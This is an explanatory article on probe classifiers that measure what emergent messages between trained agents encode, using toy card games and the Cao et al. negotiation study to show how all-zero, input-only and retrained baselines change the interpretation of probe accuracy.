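# Probe classifiers for learned messages, and the baselines their scores need

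## What is a probe on learned messages?

A probe on learned messages is a small classifier trained to predict some hidden quantity from the messages that artificial agents send each other. The method belongs to the study of emergent communication, which *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes as research on agents that learn to communicate by working on shared tasks. The agents start with random settings and, by training together, develop a code that serves their task but that a human observer cannot read. Probes are one way to find out what information the code carries.

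The best-known setting is the referential game, which goes back to David Lewis's 1969 work on signalling. One agent, the sender, gets a picture, such as one of a pencil, and emits a message. The other agent, the receiver, gets the message and a pool of pictures that includes the pencil, and picks one. Both agents get a reward if the pick is correct, whatever symbols the sender used. Both are neural networks that start with random weights, so at first the sender emits arbitrary symbols and the receiver guesses. After each batch of games, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded choices more likely. If the sender happens to emit symbol 7 for the pencil and the receiver happens to pick the pencil, the sender becomes slightly more likely to emit 7 for pencils, and the receiver becomes slightly more likely to pick pencils when it gets 7. Over many thousands of games, these adjustments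 produce a convention that the designers did not choose.

A learned channel is a route for messages whose code arises through training, without the designers specifying it. The messages can be strings of arbitrary symbols, as in the negotiation game in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), where task success was the only training signal. They can also be vectors, which are lists of real numbers.

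Rising reward is the usual evidence that a channel works, but *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls it "only a coarse measure". In a referential game, the agents can only signal and pick, so better scores reflect better communication. In a game where the agents also move, trade or bargain, one training method may earn more than another only because its agents act better. A gain from adding a channel can also mislead. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports pairs of language models in which the channel added up to 15.44 points of accuracy, but swapping in messages from unrelated questions changed accuracy by at most 0.60 points.

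Even when success at a task proves that agents communicate, it doesn't show what their messages convey. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) studied agents trained on images of handwritten digits. It grouped the images by the message the agents sent for them and counted how many showed the most common digit in their group. The messages matched the digits almost perfectly when the receiver had to reconstruct the image, but much less closely when it had to pick the image out of a pool, without any supervision from the digit labels. The agents still succeeded at the picking task, so their messages must have distinguished the images somehow, but the reward didn't show which features they used.

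To build a probe, a researcher freezes the weights of both agents and has them play many games. Freezing matters because the code of agents that are still learning can drift, and early and late messages would then mean different things. For each game, the researcher records the message transcript (the full sequence of messages), the task inputs (anything else the probe will receive, such as the pool of items that two negotiators are dividing), and the target variable (the hidden quantity the probe has to predict). The researcher then trains a classifier, the probe, on some of the games and has it predict the target variable in the rest. *Emergent Communication* (2022), a study of generalisation in Lewis games, uses a closely related procedure. It freezes the original pair and trains a new receiver, which serves as the probe, from scratch on the sender's messages.

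### A sender with four symbols

In an invented example, a sender sees a red or blue card and emits one of the symbols A, B, C and D. The receiver cannot see the card. A researcher freezes the agents and records 300 games, using 200 to train the probe and 100 to test it. The target variable is the card's colour, and there are no task inputs besides the message.

| Symbol | Red, training | Blue, training | Probe's prediction | Red, test | Blue, test | Correct, test |
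|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | red | 29 | 4 | 29 |
| B | 40 | 10 | red | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 15 | 35 | blue | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| D | 5 | 30 | blue | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | | 60 | 40 | 77 |

With so few messages, training the probe is just counting. For each symbol, the probe predicts the colour that appeared with it more often in the training games. Its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is (60 + 40 + 35 + 30)/200 = 82.5% on the training games and 77/100 = 77% on the test games. The test accuracy is the one to report, because the rule was fitted to the training games, including any chance patterns in them.

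The 77% score needs a baseline for comparison. A person who ignored the messages and always answered "red", the most common colour, would be right in 60 of the 100 test games, so knowing the symbol adds 17 percentage points. If 77 of the test cards had been red, a score of 77% would have been no better than always answering "red".

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* applies the same calculation to digits, with ten labels instead of two. It calls the result message purity and interprets it as the highest accuracy any classifier from messages to digits could reach.

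In this example, A and B both indicate red, so the probe treats them alike. But the sender might use A for red circles and B for red squares, and a probe for colour would not show this. Each probe tests for one target variable, which the researcher has to think of beforehand.

### Linear probes and small networks

Counting stops working once messages get longer. An alphabet of ten symbols allows a million possible six-symbol messages, and most of them will never appear in the training games. The probe then has to generalise from parts of messages that appeared in training.

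The simplest classifier that can do so is linear. It gives each feature of the message a weight for each possible answer, adds up the weights, and picks the answer with the highest total. In the notation of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, its output is

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of numbers that represents the input, *W* holds the weights and *b* holds one offset per answer. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that sum to one. For the card game, *h* has four entries, a one for the symbol that the sender emitted and zeros for the others (a one-hot vector). *W* then has one weight per pair of symbol and colour, and the linear probe can reproduce the table's rule exactly.

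A linear probe cannot decode some codes. Suppose the sender uses two symbols, each either A or B, and sends AA or BB for a red card and AB or BA for a blue one. The messages determine the colour completely, but neither position helps on its own. A linear probe gives AA and BB together the same total score as AB and BA together, since each pair contains every symbol once in every position, so it cannot rank both red messages above both blue ones. A small neural network can, because it has a layer of units between message and answer that can respond to combinations of symbols.

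The choice of classifier therefore affects what a probe tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable, and a linear probe tests only for the latter. If it scores no better than guessing, the information may be missing or may be present in a form the probe cannot use. The more flexible network can memorise its training examples. Alain and Bengio point out that a very large model can fit even random labels, and that a probe that did so would give "entirely meaningless" measurements. Testing on unseen games guards against mistaking memorisation for evidence that the messages contain the information.

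### Messages and activations

Many probes in the literature take an agent's activations as input, rather than its messages. Activations are the numbers that the agent's layers compute between observation and output. For example, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies language models that play games of incomplete information. It uses linear probes on a frozen model's hidden states to predict facts the model cannot observe, such as an opponent's private cards or secret role. High accuracy would show that the model has inferred something about its opponent, but not whether any of this information reaches another agent. A probe on messages has access only to what one agent sends the other.

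*CoLA* (2026), a system that coordinates robot arms through a learned channel, allows probes of both an arm's own features and its messages on one task. The target was the colour of a marker, and chance was 33.3%. A linear probe on one arm's 832 features identified the colour in 100% of episodes. Accuracy was 73.3% on the arm's 64-number message and 33.3% on messages from a model trained with the channel cut. The arm's features evidently contained the colour in full, and its messages carried only part of that information. But the 73.3% comes from a majority vote over all the time steps of an episode. On single time steps, the message probe reached 44.2%, against 39.7% for the model with the cut channel, so any one message held little information about the colour. The experiment had only 150 episodes.

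That the message lags behind the activations is no surprise. If the colour *X* affects the activations *Y*, and the message *Z* depends on the colour only through *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality. It limits the information itself and places no such limit on the accuracy of a particular probe, so a linear probe may do better on a message than on the activations behind it if the message presents the same fact in a simpler form.

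### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues split communication into two conditions, one for the sender and one for the receiver. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. The sender in the card game meets this condition because the colour of the card changes the probability of each symbol.

An agent shows positive listening if it behaves differently when it receives another agent's message than when it receives a vector of zeros. For example, a receiver that answers "red" whatever symbol arrives does not show positive listening.

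A probe measures only positive signalling. Once the games are recorded, the calculation doesn't involve the receiver, so the probe in the card game scores 77% whether the receiver relies on every symbol or on none. In practice, positive signalling can occur without positive listening. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages were informative about their own next actions, but in the great majority of test games those messages made no difference to what the other agent did. Lowe and colleagues also acknowledge that both definitions are very loose, since almost any agent with a channel will satisfy them to some degree. A probe estimates the degree of positive signalling for one target variable at a time.

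### From network layers to language models

The word "probe" in this sense comes from work on single networks. Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points. Each probe had its own weights but could not influence the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.31 at the last block of layers. No layer can add information about the picture, so the error must have fallen because each block put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. They also noted that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, so a probe could test any part of a model for information about any factor.

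Researchers applied the idea to messages mainly by changing the probe's input. In 2018, Cao and colleagues predicted negotiators' hidden preferences from the transcript and the item pool. A year later, Lowe and colleagues, citing the earlier work on layers, trained "action classifier probes" to predict an opponent's move with and without its message. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021) reversed the prediction. Its classifiers used data from 1,000 episodes to predict which symbol the agent would send, given a quantity from the task. This also detects a dependence between symbol and quantity, but the accuracy is for predicting symbols, so it can't be compared with the accuracy of a probe that predicts the quantity.

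Probes can now also be applied to the messages that language models send each other. Agents built on these models normally exchange text, which anyone can read, but *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods that pass internal states instead. Some send embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) at the model's input. Others send hidden states, the vectors that each layer outputs for each token, or the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from every attention layer so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the sender's last-layer hidden states go through a small trained adapter and then into the receiver's input in place of word embeddings.

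Such messages are far larger than a string of symbols, with thousands of numbers per token in many models, and Liu lists the fact that humans can't read them among the approach's main drawbacks. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) apply the older distinction to these messages. To measure positive signalling, they test whether the message reveals that the sender's own answer is correct. They estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between the message and the answer's correctness, then compare it with the value obtained after shuffling the labels. They state that a positive result shows what the message encodes, and that separate tests are needed to study how the receiver uses it.

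## How is such a probe built and scored?

The probe for the card game could work by counting because there were only four possible messages. Cao and colleagues studied conversations several turns long, in which either of two negotiators might be revealing three hidden numbers, so their probe had to take whole sequences of symbols as input and predict several quantities at once.

### The negotiation game

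Two agents, A and B, divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game starts with a random pool of zero to five items of each type, which both agents see. Each agent also gets its own random utility for each type, a whole number from 0 to 10 that gives the value of one such item to that agent. Neither agent sees the other's utilities.

A moves first, and then the agents alternate. On its turn, an agent makes a proposal, which lists how many items of each type it would keep, and it may also send a message. Alternatively, it can end the game by accepting the other agent's latest proposal. If B accepts a proposal *p* from A, the rewards are

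*R*<sub>A</sub> = *u*<sub>A</sub> · *p* and *R*<sub>B</sub> = *u*<sub>B</sub> · (*i* − *p*)

where *i* is the pool, *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the utilities, and the dot means multiplying type by type and adding up. Both agents get nothing if they agree on a proposal for more items than the pool holds, or if they run out of turns. With a fixed limit of ten turns, A could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that B had to accept, so Cao and colleagues drew the limit at random between four and ten.

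The agents can have two channels. The proposal channel shows each proposal to the other agent, so its meaning is fixed from the start. The learned channel, which Cao and colleagues call the linguistic channel, carries up to six symbols per turn from an alphabet of eleven. Its messages don't commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot check them. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Three symbols are enough to encode an agent's utilities, since they can form 1,331 strings and there are only 1,330 possible sets of utilities (the rules exclude three zeros).

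When the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make proposals, and these still determine the rewards, but each agent must accept or refuse the other's proposals without seeing them. The accepted proposal is then hidden, like the utilities, and a probe can be trained to predict it from the messages.

Cao and colleagues trained some pairs of agents to be selfish and others to be prosocial. Each selfish agent gets only its own reward. Both prosocial agents in a pair get the sum *R*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>B</sub>, which is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it more. Neither agent can work out this division alone, so prosocial agents have a reason to share their utilities.

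One recorded game between prosocial agents had a pool of four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A valued each pepper at 1, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 9, while B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. A sent the symbol 3 six times, with a hidden proposal to keep the cherries and the strawberry. B replied with 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4, which was the only new input A received before its next turn. A then repeated its six 3s but proposed to keep only the cherries, leaving the strawberry to B, who valued it slightly more. This division was worth 35 to A and 38 to B. The total of 73 was the highest possible, compared with 72 for A's first proposal.

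### Two encoders and nine classifiers

The probe uses a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, to turn a transcript into a single vector. An LSTM reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each step, trained components called gates control how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new element to add, and how much of the result to pass on. Each update depends on the existing memory, so the final vector can reflect the order and combinations of symbols.

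One LSTM encodes the message transcript and another encodes the three numbers of the item pool. The probe concatenates the two vectors and feeds the result to nine linear classifiers. Three predict A's utilities, three predict B's, and three predict the accepted proposal, with one classifier per item type in each set. If B accepted A's last proposal in the game above, the nine correct answers would be 1, 7, and 9 for A's utilities; 7, 0, and 10 for B's; and 0, 5, and 0 for the proposal.

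Only this last layer is linear. Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on fixed features, whereas the LSTMs here are part of the probe and learn to produce features that suit the classifiers. The whole probe can therefore decode a combination code like the one with AA and BB for red, which a purely linear probe cannot. A high score means that a small recurrent network can recover the target from the symbols, which is a weaker finding than linear decodability.

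The pool is worth including because B might use the same symbols for different utilities depending on which items are available, and a probe without the pool could not tell these cases apart. But the pool also lets the probe predict some things without the messages, so its score needs baselines.

Cao and colleagues scored the probe by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the games into ten parts, trained the probe on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. The score is the average over the ten tests, and it is trustworthy only if the parts are independent.

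The probe's score is its accuracy averaged over the three item types. A prediction counts as correct only if it is exact, so predicting 6 for a utility of 7 is as wrong as predicting 0. The average doesn't show how often the probe gets all three of an agent's utilities right. With an average of 81%, all three could be correct in as few as 43% of games, if no game had more than one error, or in as many as 81%, if every game with an error had all three wrong.

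### What the probe found

The table gives the accuracies that Cao and colleagues report for the learned channel. The main figures for the two kinds of pairs come from the full probe, which gets the real messages and the real pool. The figures in brackets come from the input-only baseline, which gets the real pool but zeros in place of the messages. In the last row, both inputs are zeros.

| | A's utilities | B's utilities | Accepted proposal |
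|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish pairs | 21% | 25% | 94% (94%) |
| Prosocial pairs | 26% | 81% | 80% (57%) |
| All-zero baseline | 20% | 20% | 17% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that prosocial agents split into a speaker, B, which communicates its utilities, and a listener, A, which compares them with its own and proposes the best division. The probe recovers B's utilities far more often than the all-zero baseline does, but does little better than that baseline on A's. The messages also raise accuracy on the proposal from 57% to 80%.

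A perfect score on B's utilities was unlikely. One item type in six has a quantity of zero, and B's utility for an absent item doesn't affect the reward, so training gives B no reason to report it.

The proposal scores fit this account closely. Suppose that A knows B's utilities exactly, gives all items of a type to whoever values them more, and settles ties at random. An observer who knows only the pool can be sure of the one entry in six where there is nothing to divide, and has to guess between all and nothing for the rest. The expected accuracy is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2, or 58%. An observer who also knows B's utilities, but not A's, can guess who values the items more about 75% of the time, which raises the expected accuracy to 79%. The probe's actual scores were 57% and 80%. The agreement doesn't prove that A follows this rule, but it explains why even a transcript that fully revealed B's utilities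 would leave the proposal uncertain, because the proposal also depends on A's utilities, which never enter the conversation.

The selfish pairs have the highest score in the table, but Cao and colleagues attribute none of it to communication. These agents propose to keep everything on every turn, so the accepted proposal is nearly always a copy of the pool. An agent loses nothing by accepting such an offer, since it also gets zero if the game ends without agreement. The probe can learn to copy the pool with or without seeing messages, and it scores 94% either way.

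### Symbol counts and rewards

Besides using the probe, Cao and colleagues counted how often each symbol appeared in each turn and position, and how often each pair of neighbouring symbols appeared. Most messages from selfish agents repeated one fixed symbol, regardless of the pool. The prosocial A's messages were similarly uninformative, like the six 3s in the recorded game. B used many different symbols, with a few common pairs and many rare ones.

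The counts can rule out communication more directly than a probe can. If a sender always emits the same string, its symbols carry no information about any target variable. Variety is weaker evidence that a sender is communicating, because random symbols also vary. For B, the probe therefore adds a link between the varied symbols and B's utilities, which the counts cannot provide.

The rewards show whether the agents split the items well. Cao and colleagues divided the agents' combined reward by the maximum possible for each game, then averaged the results over 20 training runs with 128 games each.

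| | Proposal channel | Learned channel | Both channels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish pairs | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial pairs | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents could negotiate when they saw each other's binding proposals, but they did no better with the learned channel than with no communication. Their score of 0.75 is roughly what they would get if one agent took everything. An agent's utility for an item averages 5, and the higher of two agents' utilities averages about 6.8, so a division that ignores one agent's preferences earns around 73% of the maximum.

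For prosocial agents, the learned channel raised the share from 0.95 to 0.99. The gain is small because they already do well without it. If A keeps every item type it values above 5 and gives away the rest, the pair can expect about 93% of the maximum. The channel removed most of the remaining loss and made the outcome more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.02.

The evidence from reward depends on the set-up. With a fixed limit of ten turns, Cao and colleagues found that prosocial pairs reached 0.85 with neither channel, 0.95 with the learned channel and about the same, 0.96, with the proposal channel. Selfish pairs went from 0.23 with neither channel to 0.74 with the learned channel. This jump is odd if selfish agents have nothing to tell each other, and the paper doesn't explain it. Higher reward alone doesn't show that the agents are communicating, since an extra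 channel may also change training. An unofficial re-implementation, ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), did not reproduce the prosocial gain. Its prosocial pairs reached about 0.83 with the learned channel and at least 0.90 with no channel, although these are rough figures from training games with somewhat different settings.

### Later work on selfish agents

Cao and colleagues saw their result for selfish agents as support for the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 analysis of cheap talk. In their summary, agents whose interests diverge by any finite amount should not be expected to communicate. This overstates the theory, in which a moderately biased adviser can still reveal roughly what is true. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeated the interpretation and cited a similar negative result by Jaques and colleagues.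 Cao and colleagues suspected that their result was partly due to the one-off games. Their agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a partner for misleading messages.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) explains this failure by arguing that communication emerges only when both agents benefit from it. The original rules arguably don't meet this condition, because B must accept or refuse without seeing the offer, and an honest message from A would mainly help B refuse a greedy offer. After a small change to the negotiation game, competitive agents did learn to communicate. In a separate sender-receiver game with adjustable conflict, agents communicated more when they shared more interests. The evidence from the negotiation game was reward rather than a probe score, so it can't be compared directly with the 25% for B's utilities. Still,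 the result suggests that the selfish row in the probe table describes selfish agents under the original rules, not selfish agents in general.

A probe trained on messages from many stages of a sender's learning may have to decode several incompatible codes at once, so it could report little information where a probe on one frozen sender would find a lot. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learning sender that wants its receiver to choose higher numbers than the receiver would like. The receiver knows the sender's current code and always makes its best response. The sender never settled on a stable code. In simulations, it used one message for all high values and nearly distinct messages for the lower ones, but kept shifting the lower messages upwards to exaggerate. The messages were still highly informative at any given moment, and both sides did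 better than in the best equilibrium of the 1982 model.

Codes also differ between pairs of agents. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one prosocial A with five prosocial partners and compared how often each partner used each pair of symbols. The rank correlations between partners ranged from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a probe trained on one partner's messages can't be expected to work on another's.

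### The procedure in general

Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, applied the same procedure outside negotiation, to agents that move while they communicate, in a two-player version of Pong and a game of collecting targets. They recorded 300,000 time steps and kept those at which replacing the incoming message changed the receiver's action probabilities by more than a small threshold. Because the agents sent meaningful messages only when they could not succeed without coordination, the discarded steps would have diluted the data. The resulting accuracy therefore applies only to moments when the receiver is sensitive to messages. Wolff and colleagues then labelled the steps according to a hypothesis, such as that the messages encode positions, and trained one classifier on the messages and another on the full observations. They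 tested on a separate recording of 30,000 steps instead of using cross-validation.

A researcher who wants to build a probe of this kind can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the target variable from a hypothesis about what the agents need to tell each other, and list its possible values.
2. Freeze the agents and have one pair play many new games. Train a separate probe for each pair.
3. Record the message transcript, the task inputs and the true value of the target for every game. Save quantities that the agents never reveal, such as hidden proposals, because the log is the only place to find them later.
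4. Count the symbols by sender, turn and position. If a sender's messages never vary, any success of the probe must have another source.
5. Choose an encoder that suits the messages. A table of counts is enough for a handful of symbols, a linear classifier can handle short messages with a simple code, and an LSTM can handle long transcripts in which order matters. Report which parts of the probe are trained and which are linear.
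6. Set aside test games, or divide the games into folds, before fitting anything. Use only training games to choose the probe's size and settings.
7. Train the full probe and compute its accuracy on the test games. Where the target has several parts, report the accuracy for each part and the share of games with every part correct, as well as the average.
8. Repeat the scoring with an all-zero transcript, and again with zeros for both inputs. Do this for every target variable. Cao and colleagues give the input-only figure for the proposal but not for the utilities, so their table doesn't show how much the pool contributed to the 81%.

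## What does the probe score when the messages are replaced by zeros?

A probe can predict the outcome of a negotiation without information from the messages, because some outcomes are common and others can be inferred from the item pool. Replacing the probe's inputs with zeros shows how much each of these contributes to the score.

When zeros replace both the transcript and the task inputs, the probe receives the same input for every game, so it gives the same answer every time. The best constant answer is the most common value of the target, so the probe's score, called the all-zero baseline, depends only on how often each value occurs. In the card game, this baseline is 60%, the share of red cards in the test games.

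The input-only baseline measures what an observer could predict from the task inputs without seeing any messages. Subtracting it from the full probe's score gives the messages' contribution:

contribution = *S*(*m*, *x*) − *S*(0, *x*)

where *S* is the accuracy, *m* is the transcript, *x* stands for the task inputs, and 0 means zeros. Subtracting the all-zero baseline, *S*(0, 0), would wrongly credit the messages with everything that the task inputs reveal.

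Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose the same subtraction for probes of language models. One probe gets a baseline input with the representation under study, and the other gets the baseline input with zeros. They add that any constant could replace the zeros, and that a probe trained on the baseline input alone would also work.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a result. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, tested systems that answer questions about a simulated house from a series of images. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, and the full system scored 64.0%. A system given the question and zeros in place of the images still scored 48.8%, partly because half of the bathtubs in the questions were grey. The images therefore added about 15 points, although comparing the full system with the most common answer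 would suggest that they added 44.

The messages' contribution can even be negative. When Thomason and colleagues trained agents to follow written directions, zeroing the images raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 19.6% to 22.1% under one training method. Images give a model more chance patterns to fit, even though they remove no information from the directions. A probe that does slightly worse with messages than without them has probably overfitted to chance patterns in the messages.

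### The baselines in the negotiation study

The table applies the subtraction to the accepted proposal in the study by Cao and colleagues. The last three columns use their figures. The constant-guess column follows from the rules of the game and a simple model of how each kind of pair behaves, not from their paper.

| | Best constant guess (calculated) | Input-only baseline | Full probe | Messages' contribution |
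|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish pairs | 17% | 94% | 94% | 0 points |
| Prosocial pairs | 58% | 57% | 80% | 23 points |

The selfish agents' accepted proposals nearly always copy the pool, so each quantity from 0 to 5 is about equally likely. Any constant guess is therefore right about one time in six, and the messages contribute 0 points.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents tell each other nothing, because messages could have added at most six points to what the pool already predicts. Even if the selfish agents had described their utilities truthfully, the proposal would hardly have depended on those utilities, so the probe could not have used them to predict it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls what simple inputs already predict the floor, what all the available information could predict the ceiling, and the distance between them the headroom. Headroom disappears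 if the target barely depends on the hidden variable, as here, or if the evidence reveals too little about that variable. Selfish agents also repeat fixed symbols, which is better evidence that they tell each other nothing.

For prosocial pairs, the calculation in which each item type goes whole to the agent that values it more gave 58% for an observer who knows only the pool. A probe that answered 0 every time would do equally well, because the accepted proposal contains a 0 for every type missing from the pool and for half of the types that are present. Knowing that there are four peppers narrows the answer to 0 or 4, but choosing between them is still a coin toss. (A score in bits would register the narrowing, while accuracy does not.)

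Cao and colleagues report a single all-zero score of 17% for the proposal, for both selfish and prosocial pairs. This fits the selfish pairs and is also what random guessing among six values would score. It is far too low as a baseline for prosocial pairs, where the correct figure is 57%. Subtracting 17% from 80% would credit the messages with 63 points instead of 23.

Under the same model, knowing B's utilities as well as the pool raises the expected accuracy only to about 79%. B's messages could therefore be expected to add about 21 points, and the probe gained essentially all of that. This makes the 23-point gain look more impressive. Most of the gain must also come from items that the pool contained. If the probe always gets absent types right, its accuracy on the others rose from about 48% to about 76%.

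The utility baselines are harder to make sense of. Cao and colleagues report 20% for both agents, but a constant guess should be right about 9% of the time, since each utility is drawn evenly from eleven values. The rule against three zeros changes this by less than a tenth of a point, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The choice of baseline matters most for the low scores. The probe reached 21% and 25% on the utilities of the selfish agents and 26% on those of the prosocial A. These scores are only one to six points above the 20% baseline, so the agents could reasonably be called uninformative. They are 12 to 17 points above the 9% baseline, and if that is the right comparison, something in the probe's input must predict the utilities. The 20% is probably the fairer baseline if it comes from the same games and the same scoring as the other figures, because whatever raised it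 may have raised them too. But even this is uncertain, because a single baseline row cannot represent the selfish and prosocial pairs' games separately. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion about B, whose 81% is at least 61 points above either baseline.

The game draws the pool and the utilities independently, so the missing input-only score for the utilities should equal the all-zero score. That independence could fail in the recorded games, because only games that end in agreement have an accepted proposal. If the researchers kept only those games, some combinations of pool and utilities may have become more common than others. This could hardly produce the 81%, but it could account for much of the six-point gain on A's utilities, and only the missing baseline would show whether it does.

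### Retraining on zeros, or zeros at test time

A researcher can get a score on zeros either by training and testing a new probe on zeroed inputs, or by training the probe on real messages and replacing them with zeros only for testing. Cao and colleagues do not state which they did, and the two methods can give very different results.

The card game shows why. A linear probe for two colours can add an offset to the symbol's weight and predict "red" if the total is positive and "blue" if it is negative. For example, the weights for A, B, C and D might be 2.5, 1.4, −0.8 and −1.8, with an offset of 0. Raising the offset to 1 and lowering every weight by 1 leaves every total the same, because every real message contains exactly one symbol, so the probe still scores 77%. Lowering the offset to −1 and raising every original weight by 1 also leaves the totals and the score unchanged.

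On an all-zero message, the weights contribute nothing, so the offset alone determines the answer. The probe with an offset of 1 always answers "red" and scores 60%, while the probe with an offset of −1 always answers "blue" and scores 40%. Nothing in the real messages favored either offset, so the score on zeros depends on which one training happened to produce. A probe retrained on zeros can adjust only its offset. Since 120 of the 200 training cards were red, it learns to answer "red" and scores 60%.

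If using zeros at test time gives the wrong baseline, that baseline is usually too low, which makes the messages look more informative than they are. This is because no constant answer can beat the most common one, except by chance in a small test set. The same holds when the probe keeps its real task inputs, provided that retraining works well, because retraining optimizes how the probe uses those inputs.

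*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect in image classifiers by replacing a random 90% of the input features in ImageNet photographs with the average value of the colour channel. A network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the features therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and most of the drop came from testing the network on a kind of image it had never seen. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value counts as uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

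Later work treats this as a general problem with removing inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists zeros, averages, resampled values and added noise as replacements that can all create inputs absent from training, so that the result may reflect the model's behaviour on nonsense. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing words from a text and recommends training the model on examples with words removed. For a large model this is expensive. A probe is small, so there is little reason not to retrain it. (The receiver is a different matter, since Lowe and colleagues warn that zeroed messages can make an agent fail even if the real ones contain nothing useful, and a retrained agent would no longer be the one under study.)

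Zeros are not a neutral filler in the negotiation game, because a pool of three zeros is legal and means there is nothing to divide. Such a pool occurs in one of every 216 games on average. If the zeros enter the encoder as ordinary quantities, a probe trained on real games should predict 0 for every item type. That prediction is right about 17% of the time for selfish pairs and about 58% of the time for prosocial ones, so the shared 17% is hard to get from prosocial games by either procedure. The 20% for utilities is also hard to explain, because any constant prediction, learned or arbitrary, should match about 9% of evenly drawn utilities.

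A retrained probe can learn from how the researcher removed the input. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in the benchmark that Hooker and colleagues introduced, where the altered pixels differ from picture to picture. Transcripts of zeros avoid most of this problem if they are identical in every game, including in length. If the researcher replaces each symbol with a zero but keeps the original number of turns, a recurrent probe can still count the turns. If all the zeroed transcripts have one fixed length, the measured contribution of the messages includes whatever the length of the conversation reveals.

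In the negotiation study this effect is probably small, because prosocial games with the learned channel lasted 3.71 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. In games that run longer when agents disagree, the number of turns might be quite predictive. Keeping the original length is better for testing what the symbols contribute.

### When a message makes sense only with the task inputs

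It might seem simpler to leave the task inputs out of the probe altogether and compare a probe on messages with a probe on inputs. But a message can be useless alone and still complete the answer. In another invented card game, both agents can see a lamp that is on or off, and only the sender sees the card. All four combinations of lamp and colour are equally common, and the sender uses this code:

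| Lamp | Card | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| On | Red | A |
| On | Blue | B |
| Off | Red | B |
| Off | Blue | A |

The symbols A and B each appear equally often with red and blue cards, so a probe given only the messages scores 50%. The lamp alone doesn't predict the card's color, so the input-only baseline is also 50%. A probe given both the message and the lamp can reach 100%. This relation is called exclusive-or because the answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

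Subtracting the separate probes' scores would give 50 − 50 = 0 and suggest that the sender communicates nothing. Hewitt and colleagues call this comparison baselined probing and give a similar example from language. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a word's identity predicts its tag well. A representation that encoded the tag only for ambiguous words would score lower than word identity, even though it contains exactly the information that word identity lacks. When both probes receive the baseline input, the representation only has to supply that missing information.

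Giving both probes the word embeddings changed the results for RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above those embeddings. In the separate comparison, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. When both probes had the embeddings, the information the embeddings lacked lasted into deeper layers, and only the information they already contained decayed.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) built an exclusive-or into a dataset of sentence pairs, where a model has to judge how the second sentence relates to the first. The researchers added one code word to each sentence. Three combinations of code words indicated each of the three labels, and no single code word identified a label. In the purest version of the test, a model needed both sentences to beat chance, and with both it could be perfect. An input-only baseline at chance therefore doesn't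 show that the task inputs are irrelevant, because they may be needed to decode the messages.

Thomason and colleagues found a less artificial case in a set of questions about kitchen scenes, which the set's designers had randomised. A model given only the question scored 41.7%, exactly the rate of the most common answer. A model given only the scene scored 43.5%, and one given both scored 88.3%.

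The probe must be able to combine the two inputs as well as receive them. A linear classifier gets at most three of the four rows in the table right, failing as it did on the code with AA and BB for red. The probe that Cao and colleagues describe has a related limit. Only its linear classifiers combine the transcript with the pool, so the pool can add to the total for each answer but cannot reverse what a symbol contributes.

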